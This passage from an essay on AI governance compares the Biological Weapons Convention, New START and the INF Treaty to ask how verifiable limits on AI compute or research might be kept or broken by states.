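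Still, these states agreed to start, and they did so for weapons that armies already want. Hendrycks and colleagues think restraint is implausible in roughly this case. The text will show restraint only if it forbids something that a major power was planning to do.

### Agreements that states kept and broke

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the standard warning that a state may sign a limit and then break it. The treaty banned a whole class of weapons but had no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, signed it, and then greatly expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people in laboratories with civilian cover. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no proof of the programme's size until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed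 one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992.

This case matters for AI for two reasons. First, a very large staff kept the programme secret for some fifteen years in a police state, and anyone designing a verification plan that relies on whistleblowers has to take that into account. Second, Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme, said he had believed the Americans were cheating too. In the game, a state that expects its rival to cheat has much less reason to be honest, and there were no inspections to correct his mistake.

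The United States and Russia did much better with New START, the 2010 treaty that limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Both reached the limit by the February 2018 deadline. They carried out 328 inspections and exchanged thousands of notices about missile and bomber movements. Russia stopped cooperating with inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026. Nobody established that Russia had secretly built a much larger deployed force while the limits applied.

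The nuclear arms agreement was easier to keep. Missiles and bombers are big, inspectors knew where to look, and a few dozen hidden warheads would have changed almost nothing between countries with thousands. Imperfect detection was enough because neither side could gain a decisive advantage from a single violation.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 falls between these cases. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under it by 1991. Inspectors were stationed at a missile factory in each country, and because the treaty banned all ground-launched missiles of certain ranges, finding even one would prove a violation. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States says Russia began testing a banned missile later that decade, which Russia denies. Meanwhile, both governments had begun to complain that other countries were free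 to build such missiles, and the Americans were mainly concerned about China.

A cap on training compute would resemble the missile treaties, because chips can be counted and large data centres are hard to hide. It would be more likely to last if inspections never expired and every important state took part. China's participation would be new, because it has never accepted a treaty limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal. A ban on AI research would be much more like the ban on biological weapons, because the work can be done in small laboratories and plausibly explained as civilian.

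AI differs most from all three in how fast it advances. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the missile treaty, and in 2019 it left the treaty. The forbidden missile had no decisive effect in those five years. If the trend METR measured continued for five years, the length of the tasks AI can complete would double about 17 times.
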